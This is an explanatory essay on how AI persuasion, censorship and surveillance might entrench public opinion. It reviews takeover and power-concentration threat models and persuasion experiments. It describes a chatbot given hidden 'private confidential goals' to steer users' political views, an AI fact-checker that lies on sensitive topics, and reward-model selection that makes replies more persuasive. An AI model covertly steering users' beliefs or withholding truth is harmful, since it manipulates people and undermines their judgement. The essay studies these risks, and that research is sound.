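# AI persuasion, censorship and surveillance as threats to public belief formation

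## How public beliefs form and where AI enters

Public beliefs are the views that members of a society hold on shared concerns, such as whether a vaccine is safe, whether an election was fair, or whether rents should be capped. Hardly anyone can investigate many of these questions alone. A voter with a firm view on import tariffs, for example, has seldom studied trade data and relies mostly on what journalists, politicians, teachers and friends have said, along with some personal experience of prices. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now part of this process. They discuss politics with people, sort and remove what people post and read, and help governments and companies track what people do. Some researchers fear that these uses together could make a public opinion permanent.

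### Arguments, information and what others say

Suppose a town council wants to ban cars from the high street. A resident making up her mind hears arguments from shopkeepers and cyclists. She looks up facts such as the number of accidents or what happened in other towns. She also learns from what her neighbours say, both about what may be true and about what she can safely say aloud.

People who believe they are in a minority tend to speak less, for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the other side look bigger, which discourages others who share their view from speaking. Political scientists call this a spiral of silence. It can end with most people privately holding one view while wrongly thinking that most others hold the opposite. "Public opinion" can therefore mean either what people privately think or what they say in front of others, and the two can be opposites.

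AI can act on each influence. Persuasion changes the arguments residents hear, as when a chatbot debates the car ban with them. Censorship makes criticism of the ban harder to find, for example when the software that orders posts on the town's online forum pushes it far down the page. Under surveillance, where software reads residents' messages and links them to names, they may not dare to criticise the ban.

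Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. A shopkeeper persuades her neighbour when she shows him the takings from a nearby street that closed to cars, because he can check the figures or dismiss them. Manipulation means changing a belief or action by deception, or by other means that bypass the person's own judgement. The shopkeeper manipulates her neighbour if she invents a road accident involving a child. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the same distinction and notes that people easily conflate the two. Manipulation doesn't require an outright lie. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often covert, with the influencer hiding an intention or exploiting an emotional weakness.

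Some researchers use these words differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. It treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and uses "rational persuasion" for giving honest reasons. Its measure of "persuasive efficacy" therefore includes everyone whose belief or behaviour changed, whether because of good evidence or a trick. The study adds that earlier experiments on AI and human participants did not track how often the models used manipulative moves. A large measured effect in this literature shows that people changed their minds, but often does not show how they were influenced.

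Censorship means restricting what people can say, find or be told, whether by removing content, ranking it lower, refusing to provide it, or making it more difficult or expensive to share or access. The moderator of the town forum censors when he deletes posts opposing the ban, and also when he ranks them so low that nobody will see them. This definition includes restrictions that most people would welcome, such as removing spam or threats, so calling a restriction censorship does not by itself mean it is wrong.

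Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of what people say, do or ask, whether by a state or a company. For example, an employer may log every message that staff write on work computers. The log can change what staff say even if nobody ever suffers for what is in it. A council clerk who knows her messages are logged may keep a lawful criticism of a car ban to herself. This self-censorship is also known as a chilling effect.

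She may go further and tell colleagues that she likes the ban. This is preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not privately hold, out of fear or social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term in 1987, distinguishes it from silence. A critic who stays silent only removes her voice from the debate, while one who feigns support also adds a voice to the other side. To sound sincere, she must repeat arguments she does not believe, and people who are new to the question then learn from those arguments.

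Public beliefs are entrenched, or locked in, when they persist because the ordinary means of correcting them no longer work. Suppose the car ban goes badly and shops close. Normally somebody publishes the figures, residents complain, and the ban becomes the main issue in the next council election. Opinion in the town is entrenched if nobody sees the figures, unhappy residents keep quiet, and each resident takes the others' silence for contentment. A belief can also last a long time without being entrenched. People have believed for decades that smoking causes cancer, but anyone with evidence against it is still free to publish. Secret ballots are a particularly useful means of correction because they let people vote according to their real views, even in a town where everyone lies in public. They work imperfectly, because a vote for a candidate covers many issues and sometimes every serious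 candidate takes the same position.

### How developers build a language model, and who controls it

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt, which is whatever a user types. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini on language models. Several parties can shape what a chatbot tells people, at different stages and very different costs.

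The first stage is pre-training. The developer starts with a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. The developer runs an enormous collection of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the next piece of text badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The few organisations that can pay for this also choose which texts to filter out beforehand, which gives them some influence over what the model can know.

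In the next stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the model to behave in chosen ways, such as answering politely, solving mathematics problems or declining certain requests. One technique is to train the model further on examples of good answers. Another is to score its answers, often with the help of human raters, and change the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Whoever sets the scoring rules decides what counts as a good answer to a political question. This is usually the original developer, but some developers publish their models' weights, which lets other people do their own post-training. Post-training can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who adjusted highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, taken from the output of a stronger model.

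A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation, and users usually don't see it. The operator may be the developer or another firm that rents the model for its own product, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot. The operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model.

The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave some participants an otherwise identical chatbot with a passage headed "Private confidential goals" added to its system prompt. The passage concerned universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person without conditions. In one version, the model was to act as a proponent and "gently guide the conversation toward supporting it", waiting until the talk touched on jobs, money, taxes or poverty and then working in a sentence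 or two of argument. A second version had the same wording with the direction reversed. Each of these participants got the version that opposed their existing view.

It is hard to say whether such a chatbot persuades or manipulates. The user can inspect every reason it gives and reject them all, but cannot inspect its aim. Akbulut and colleagues hold that rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so a chatbot with a hidden instruction fails their test even if everything it says is true. It might pass under a definition that considers only the reasons. The stricter definition has some merit, since people ordinarily discount arguments from someone they know to be an advocate, and a user who does not know about the instruction cannot do so.

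Operators can also attach filters, separate programs that block certain questions before they reach the model or certain answers before they reach the user. A government can influence any of these stages by regulating the company in charge of it. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre, the user cannot easily tell whether the cause is missing texts in pre-training, a scoring rule in post-training, a line in the system prompt or a filter. The operator also usually receives everything the user types, and can therefore use a single chatbot to argue with people, withhold information from them and record what they ask.

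### How to read the results

To find out whether a conversation changed people's minds, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They assign participants at random to a treatment group, which has the conversation, and a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference larger than luck would produce comes from the conversation.

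Suppose 1,000 residents of the town rate their agreement with the car ban from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. Half of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for the ban, and the other half, the control group, talk to it about cooking. Afterwards the first group averages 58 and the control group 52. The control group rose 2 points without hearing the chatbot's argument, perhaps because the local paper ran a favourable story that week. The effect of the conversation about the ban is therefore 58 − 52 = 6 points, not 8.

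Those 6 points are a percentage-point effect, meaning a shift in average agreement on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a control group. Researchers use the same term for a rise in the share of people holding a view, say from 40% to 46%, so the two are easy to confuse. If the answers in the example follow a bell curve with a typical spread (a standard deviation) of 24 points, about 53% of the control group and 63% of the treatment group are above the midpoint of 50. The 6-point shift has therefore moved about 10% of residents past the midpoint. It would move far fewer in a town where nearly everyone already loved or hated the ban.

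A standard-deviation effect is the shift divided by the standard deviation, here 6 / 24 = 0.25. This lets readers compare studies that use different scales, such as a 7-point questionnaire and a 100-point slider. An effect of 0.25 means the middle person in the treatment group scores higher than about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The measured effect of 6 points also depends partly on chance. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error (at the usual 95% level) is about 3 points either way, so the true effect probably lies between 3 and 9. With 50 in each group, the margin would be more than 9 points, and the experiment could not rule out that the conversation had no effect. The 6 points are also an average, which could mean that everybody shifted a little, or that one resident in ten shifted by 60 points and the rest did not change.

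Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants discussed a topic with a model for at least five exchanges, while the control group turned over information cards instead. The researchers had chosen the cards to favour one side, just as they had told the model to do. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a slanted conversation beyond that of slanted reading. The same conversations might well have shown a larger effect against a control group that had read nothing.

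Those studies are survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people, assign them at random, and ask for their views before and after. Survey experiments are good at isolating a cause, but the participants have agreed, typically for pay, to sit through the conversation, and Simon argues that getting people's attention is the difficult part outside the laboratory. Field experiments also use random assignment, but they take place in people's ordinary lives. For example, participants might use a chatbot for their own purposes over several weeks, with only some of the chatbots given a hidden instruction. The results are closer to real influence, but the researchers lose control over how often the subject comes up.

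In an audit study, researchers send a deployed chatbot many controlled prompts, such as the same question about two different governments, and compare the answers. They may count refusals, where the chatbot openly declines to answer, and deflections, where it replies without answering the question. An audit can measure a slant precisely, but it doesn't measure whether the slant changed anyone's opinion.

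In an observational study, researchers compare groups they did not assign, such as cities that did and did not install face-recognition cameras, to see whether the number of protests differs. This kind of evidence is often all that is available on the policies of powerful states. It is also the easiest to misread. A city may buy cameras because its officials expect unrest, in which case comparing cities mixes the effect of the cameras with the reasons for buying them.

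### How many people use AI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two figures can't be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. Rijo also cites an estimate by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026, and Gemini 30%. Comscore published no margin of error, but if the estimate is roughly right, the post-training choices of two companies shape the answers to about four in five of those prompts.

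## The argument that AI could entrench public opinion

Two companies now answer most of the questions that Americans put to AI assistants. That is a lot of influence, but three television networks once had most of the American news audience, and opinion on race, war and the position of women changed a great deal while they did. The claim that AI could make an opinion permanent needs more than influence. Several writers have supplied parts of the argument, usually while worrying about something bigger, such as a world dictatorship or human extinction. Put together, it has five premises:

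1. AI makes influence cheap and effective.
2. It reaches most people.
3. Few actors control it.
4. Those actors can suppress rival voices.
5. The result outlasts the people who set it up.

The fifth premise separates entrenchment from effective propaganda, which may last only as long as the government behind it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI catastrophes might come about, makes the general point that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction fail.

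The argument also requires all five premises to be true. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But the premises can partly substitute for one another, since a government that could silence every rival would have little need for a persuasive chatbot.

### Rule that outlasts the ruler

The oldest version of the argument is almost entirely about how a regime survives its founders. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century hadn't lasted longer. He mostly blamed succession, because such a regime needs each new leader to believe in it. Senior officials who see that other countries are freer and richer lose faith, but a regime that cuts itself off stops learning from its neighbours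 and falls behind until they can overpower it.

Caplan sees a world with no freer countries as one way out of this dilemma. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely because it would have no rival to fall behind and its officials would have no better society to compare it with. In a 2008 post on Econlib, an economics site, he gave a 5% chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. In a 2005 post there, he wrote that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

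Caplan thinks totalitarian methods usually alienate the population, but that the regime can survive anyway. In his account, the regime's fate depends on the opinions of the small circle from which the next leader comes, and the opinions of ordinary subjects hardly matter.

Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. Clare argues that AI could weaken each of the three forces that have brought such regimes down: outside enemies, resistance at home and succession. A regime might win a war through a lead in AI, and might use surveillance and lie detection to find a resistance movement while it was still small. After the dictator's death, an AI system in command of the army and police could keep pursuing the same goals, with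 digital error correction to stop them drifting.

Clare nevertheless puts the chance of all this below 1%. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), which introduced the article, gives "much less than 1%" and notes that others estimate as much as 5%. The estimates differ slightly in what they measure, since Caplan asks about a thousand years and Clare about a regime that might last forever. Both writers admit they are guessing.

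### Persuasion, censorship and surveillance together

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes small groups that use AI to spread propaganda, suppress dissent and monitor the population. If they also had autonomous weapons, they could lock in their control "perhaps permanently". One of the paper's examples is a fact-checking AI, designed by an authoritarian government, that corrects most common misconceptions but gives false answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as human rights violations by certain countries. Users who had found it accurate on ordinary questions would have good reason to trust it on the sensitive ones, and little chance of noticing that those answers were false.

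Another part of the argument is that AI could let a very small group control a population without the willing help of millions of citizens. This matters for belief as well as policing, because human informers and censors have families, hear people's complaints in daily life and sometimes talk about what they know.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a small part of society would end up controlling popular narratives however widely capable AI spreads. If only a few actors have it, they can push their own narratives. If everyone has it, disinformation increases, and people retreat to a handful of sources they trust. The second route to entrenchment is less convincing, because people who choose their own sources can also drop them.

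In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar worries mainly that a small group could use AI to seize control of existing institutions, for example in a military coup with automated forces, or grow so rich that it could ignore them. She thinks both would be easier with what she calls epistemic interference, the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and act together, but she doubts that this would be enough to concentrate power on its own.

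Hadshar's invented scenario shows how it might help. Apex, a giant AI company, wants to merge with its main rival. People ask their AI advisers about the merger, and the advisers, most of which run on models from one of the two companies, argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. People need to hold this mistaken belief only until the merger has gone through. Hadshar argues that if AI systems later do all the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings lose their force, and it hardly matters whether the public comes to regret its view.

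### Entrenchment that nobody plans

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how AI could entrench public opinion without censorship or a secret police. Ideologies already compete, and some succeed partly because they urge their followers to convert others and to keep their children from leaving. Their spread is limited because people pass ideas on inaccurately and because false ideas are somewhat harder to spread. Barnes argues that very persuasive AI would weaken both limits. People would then fear that other groups' AI systems might manipulate them, and would let themselves and their children hear only their own group's systems. This could lead to stable authoritarianism, or to many isolated groups, each stuck in a different belief.

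Barnes gives a testable definition of the necessary ability. Someone from an industrialised country is told that an AI may lie to them and can show them fake videos, and they can then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI is highly competent at persuasion if there is about an even chance that they come away trusting it above other sources for the next few days. That is long enough if they come back before the trust wears off.

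When GPT-3 was still a leading language model, Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave 30% each to two milder possibilities: a companion with as much influence over a person's views as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and an assistant so reliable in daily life that its user also believes what it says about things the user can't check. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers" and thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth the size of the more standard danger of AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended.

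*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a persuader. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to run them. It treats beliefs as things that spread by copying. Until now beliefs have needed human carriers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems produce, pass on and select much of a culture's content, a harmful ideology could survive even if it ruined its followers. States have similarly relied on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, whereas a government with an automated security force might predict unrest and suppress it before the unrest put pressure on anyone.

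They add that a remedy in one area can do damage in another. Citizens who want protection from harmful AI-made culture may ask the state to regulate it, which gives the state power over how those citizens understand the world.

Even well-behaved AI products could help entrench public opinion. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes two effects on belief that existing training methods can cause. In belief homogenisation, people rely on models that developers have tuned in similar ways, and the range of ideas they express narrows. In belief reinforcement, a chatbot flatters each user's view in private, and the view hardens. Homogenisation makes people more alike while reinforcement keeps them apart, so they can't both fully describe AI's effect on public opinion. Both could get stronger if models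 also learn from their users.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a general reason why such harms could do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Some of them weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Disinformation, for instance, makes it harder to agree that there is a problem, and extreme wealth lets the most powerful people pay to avoid noticing it. Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and leaves aside, for example, the chance that AI helps detect disinformation, so readers can't judge from his paper how likely the outcome is.

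### Why opinion that looks settled can collapse

Much of this argument assumes that a public that seems to agree will keep agreeing. The study of crowds gives good theoretical reasons to doubt that.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1 to join, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker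 among them, even though the two crowds differ by only one person.

If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r is the share rioting now, then the share rioting a moment later is F(r). The process stops when F(r) = r. Large jumps can also happen when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about 4 people, but at 12.5 practically everyone joins.

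So behaviour is a poor guide to opinion. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) contrast two crowds. Members of the first have a strong interest in acting but wait in frustration for someone else to throw the first rock, while the second crowd is much less willing to act yet mobilises completely. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed similar models at about the same time, listed political revolutions, applause and bank runs among their uses.

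Timur Kuran applied thresholds to preference falsification in a 1991 article on the East European revolutions of 1989. Each citizen weighs the discomfort of pretending against the danger of speaking out, and the danger shrinks as others speak. Because people hide their views, neither the secret police nor the dissidents can tell how close the country is to revolution, and almost everyone is surprised when it happens.

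Susanne Lohmann's 1994 study of the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, adds that bystanders learn from the size of a crowd how many others are unhappy, and may conclude that the regime is worse than they had thought. Ordinary people in the crowd are much stronger evidence of this than known dissidents, who would have marched anyway. In the autumn of 1989, the Leipzig marches grew from thousands to hundreds of thousands of people within weeks.

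These two accounts suggest different uses for AI. Surveillance maintains the danger that keeps Kuran's citizens from speaking out, while censorship can prevent Lohmann's bystander from seeing the crowd he would have learned from.

### How the three uses combine

Return to the town that banned cars from its high street, and suppose that 100 residents privately oppose the ban. A resident speaks out against it when

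v × n ≥ t + s

Here n is the number of residents already speaking, v is the share of them that others can see, and t is the resident's own threshold. The last term, s, is the number of extra speakers the resident would need to see because of the fear that surveillance adds. Twenty residents speak regardless. The other 80 have thresholds from 11 to 90, one resident for each number.

Without interference, v is 1 and s is 0. The 20 initial speakers are enough to get the ten residents with thresholds from 11 to 20 to speak, which makes 30. Those 30 are enough to get the next ten to speak, and after eight rounds all 100 residents are speaking.

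| What changes | Speakers, round by round | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (v = 1, s = 0) | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 100 |
| Censorship hides 40% of speakers (v = 0.6, s = 0) | 20, 22, 23, 23 | 23 |
| Surveillance adds fear (v = 1, s = 10) | 20, 20 | 20 |
| Persuasion wins over 10 of the first 20 (v = 1, s = 0) | 10, 10 | 10 |

In this example, censorship lets residents see only 60% of the people who speak. When 20 people speak, residents see 12, so the two people with thresholds of 11 and 12 speak too. Residents then see 13.2 of the 22 speakers, which is enough for one more person to join. With 23 speaking, they see 13.8, but the next person needs to see 14, so no one else joins.

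Surveillance leaves all 20 speakers visible, but the boldest of the other 80 residents now has to see 21 speakers before joining in, rather than 11, and so stays silent. If a chatbot instead wins over ten of the original speakers, no one joins the remaining ten, because the next person needs to see 11.

Small changes can end some of these silences. If the added fear falls from 10 to 9, the 20 speakers prompt one more person to speak, those 21 prompt another, and the whole town is speaking after 80 rounds. If the chatbot wins over nine of the first 20 instead of ten, all 91 remaining opponents end up speaking. An official who looked at the town beforehand would see no sign of either outcome.

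The silence that censorship produces is more stable in this example. Raising v from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the number of speakers only from 23 to 31. Each new speaker counts as only 0.7 of a speaker to everyone else, so each step in the chain adds fewer speakers than the last. This result depends on the thresholds being evenly spaced. If many residents had thresholds near the same number, many of them could still start speaking suddenly.

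The example also shows how mild measures can reinforce one another. If the forum hides one critic in ten, and nothing else changes, the movement grows to 91. If surveillance alone adds a fear of 4, all 100 people speak. If a chatbot alone wins over four of the first 20, all 96 remaining opponents speak. Any two of these measures together leave at least 51 people speaking, but with all three, only 16 speak. Residents then see 14.4 speakers, and the boldest person still silent needs to see 15.

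Persuasion, censorship and surveillance also help each other in practice. Winning over four people had such a large effect because they were among the 20 who would have spoken regardless. If the chatbot had instead converted the four most timid residents, the movement would have grown to 51, even with the same censorship and fear. Targeting the bold residents requires knowing who they are, and surveillance can identify them. It also shows the moderator whose posts to bury. Censorship removes replies that might have undone the persuasion, and persuasion leaves fewer critics to watch.

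The rule leaves out a good deal. For example, nobody in this town falls silent again after speaking, although arrests or exhaustion would have that effect. Nobody can list a population's thresholds in advance either, so whether a country rises up or stays quiet, an analyst can afterwards find thresholds that would have produced that outcome. Cascade models were a popular explanation of the Arab Spring uprisings, and Slee (2012) criticised that use of them in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*.

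### Do the premises hold?

If persuasion is cheap, everyone can afford it. The council can run a chatbot that argues for the car ban, and the shopkeepers can run one that argues against it. Suppose every resident has one conversation, which moves them 6 points towards the chatbot's side. If half the town talks to each chatbot, average opinion doesn't change.

However, two sides with equally persuasive tools may still reach audiences of different sizes. If the council's arguments come built into an assistant that 80% of residents already use, while the shopkeepers' chatbot reaches the other 20%, the average moves 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 points towards the council. Arguments made in private conversations are also harder to answer. A shopkeeper can reply to a column in the local paper the following week, but not to an argument that a chatbot made to a neighbour at home and that nobody else saw.

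The best tools may not be available to both sides either. Hadshar notes that companies already use some unreleased models, though she accepts that strong commercial competition could keep very capable models available to everyone. Barnes's worry about sealed-off groups is a different answer to the objection, because competition between persuaders might frighten people away from each other's arguments. Each camp might then be very hard to correct, but no single actor would have entrenched the whole public's opinion.

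I think the objection is right that cheap persuasion alone doesn't entrench public opinion. Anyone who wants to use it that way must also control the channel or be able to keep competitors out of it.

People also resist messages that go against their interests. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. He says they compare a claim with what they already believe and ask what its source stands to gain, so mass propaganda mostly fails when it goes against its audience's interests. Barnes expects this on evolutionary grounds, because ancestors whom any stranger could manipulate would have done badly. She also cites figures consistent with it. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning from one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017, and the propaganda studies she looked at mostly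 found shifts of 1 or 2 percentage points in vote share.

She answers that those studies measured brief contact, often minutes of television a week. Friends and partners probably influence people far more, and AI could give everyone that kind of personal attention. Her point about the older evidence is fair, but long contact doesn't guarantee influence. The eight-week experiment with hidden instructions, described earlier, found little effect on political views.

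People probably also resist a false claim more when believing it would harm them. A family that can't afford bread will not believe for long that bread is cheap, but it can believe a false account of a massacre in a distant province without being harmed, and has little reason to check it. If so, a government would find it easier to entrench beliefs about history, foreigners and remote events than beliefs about daily life.

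Another objection is that people can stay silent without changing their minds. When fear keeps all but 20 of the town's 100 residents quiet, all 100 still oppose the car ban, and a secret ballot would show it. In that example, surveillance and censorship changed what people said and saw, but only persuasion changed what anyone believed.

Kuran replies in later work that people who grow up hearing almost no criticism have no doubts to hide, because they never meet the arguments that would have raised them. They come to believe what the older generation only pretended to believe. This makes silence dangerous, but the change takes time, and until it is complete the older generation can still set off a sudden shift in the town's public opinion.

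Kulveit and colleagues suggest another reply, which is that discontent may survive but make no difference, because the state no longer depends on the discontented. That would entrench a government rather than an opinion, since people might go on hating the government for centuries.

The least supported premise is that the entrenchment would outlast the people who caused it. An operator's successor can rewrite a system prompt as easily as the operator wrote it. Clare's dictator avoids this only by giving an AI system command of the army and shutting out every human who might change its orders. To be sure that this arrangement worked, he would have to hand over his own power while he was still alive. Hadshar observes that people who seek power may hesitate to rely on AI because it might turn on them.

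## What makes conversation with an AI persuasive

The argument that AI could entrench public opinion assumes that AI makes influence cheap and effective. Survey experiments have tested the effectiveness directly and repeatedly found that talking to a chatbot changes people's political opinions. The cause of this change matters to the argument because it affects who would have the most influence. If persuasion depended on having the largest model, a few companies would control it. If it depended on knowing each person in detail, whoever ran the surveillance would have the advantage.

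### An experiment on 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of these causes. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

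Each participant was randomly assigned one political position from a list of 707, which the researchers had balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100 and wrote a short explanation of their view. Most of them then talked to a language model prompted to persuade them of the position. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the statements again. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

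The researchers also randomised which of 19 models each participant talked to, which style of argument was recommended in the prompt, and whether the model was given information about the participant beforehand. They could therefore compare several possible causes using the same questionnaire and the same kind of participant, which is hard to do across separate studies.

| What changed | Effect without the change (points) | Points added |
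|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Sending the best of 12 draft replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |

### Model size and post-training

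Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used in pre-training and found that each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points, so a doubling would add about half a point (1.59 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.48).

The link between size and persuasiveness was clearest among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way themselves. They found no reliable link among commercial models, which each company post-trains differently. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show why. The March 2025 version moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which had probably taken about five and twelve times as much computation to train. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they can't say whether the company meant to make the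 model more persuasive.

Newer models also differ in persuasiveness by company. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 responses. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their first method was imitation. They trained models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and this added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Their second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. It worked as follows:

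1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o, and recorded how each participant's opinion had changed.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that change from the conversation up to any given point. This copy was the reward model.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 different replies to the participant's latest message (20 in the third experiment).
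4. The reward model scored all the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.
5. The participant answered, and the system repeated steps 3 and 4.

Suppose a resident tells the town council's chatbot that a car ban would keep her disabled father from the shops. One draft reply gives accident figures for the high street. Another explains that drivers with a disability permit could still use it. If people in the earlier conversations were persuaded more when a reply addressed their specific worry, the reward model will probably select the second draft. Over seven exchanges, the system would write 84 replies and show the resident seven. The persuading model's weights never change, so all the improvement comes from selection.

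Using a reward model to select among drafts added 2.3 points on average to the two open models tested. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller of the two, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That increase is close to the 51% they report as the largest gain from post-training. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts are so similar that there is little to choose between them.

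These results count both for and against the premise that few actors would control AI persuasion. A company that finds a better way to post-train a leading model can gain more persuasive power than it would by making the model a hundred times larger, and it can keep the method to itself. But models the size of Llama 3.1-8B can run on a good laptop, so a small campaign group could have had a model as persuasive as a leading company's product from a few months earlier. The group would have needed many thousands of recorded conversations to train the reward model, which is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power.

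### Prompts, personal data and conversation

A prompt is easy to change, and it made nearly as much difference as the reward model. The researchers wrote eight prompts. The plainest just instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others instructed it to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, point out that similar people agreed, or draw out the participant's own views at length before arguing, a technique from doorstep campaigning called deep canvassing. The most effective prompt, which instructed the model to present a lot of facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the plain prompt's 8.3. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the plain prompt. Both have worked for human campaigners, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest they may suit a chatbot less well because people think it has less empathy.

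Personalization made the model only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation. They also trained models and reward models on data that included age, education, party and six other personal details. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no version gained more than 1 point. This is evidence against the popular fear that a chatbot with someone's personal data could find an argument that person can't resist.

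That evidence has limits. Every participant could tell the chatbot what they thought during the conversation, so even the "non-personalised" model could adapt its arguments. The experiment therefore measured only the value of knowing about people in advance, and that information came from a short questionnaire, whereas a company may hold years of someone's chats. Surveillance could also help a persuader choose whom to talk to, as in the town example, where winning over the boldest critics mattered most. The experiment didn't test this because it assigned people to conversations at random.

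Conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and conversations with GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more than its message did. Earlier, smaller experiments had not found this advantage. Part of it may come from quantity, since a nine-minute conversation can include far more material than a 200-word message.

### The number of claims, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues think information explains most of these results. They used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Across the eight prompts, those that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

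The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and telling the model to give facts may also change the tone or length of its replies. With only eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain (0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99). In an analysis of all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness produced by the researchers' changes.

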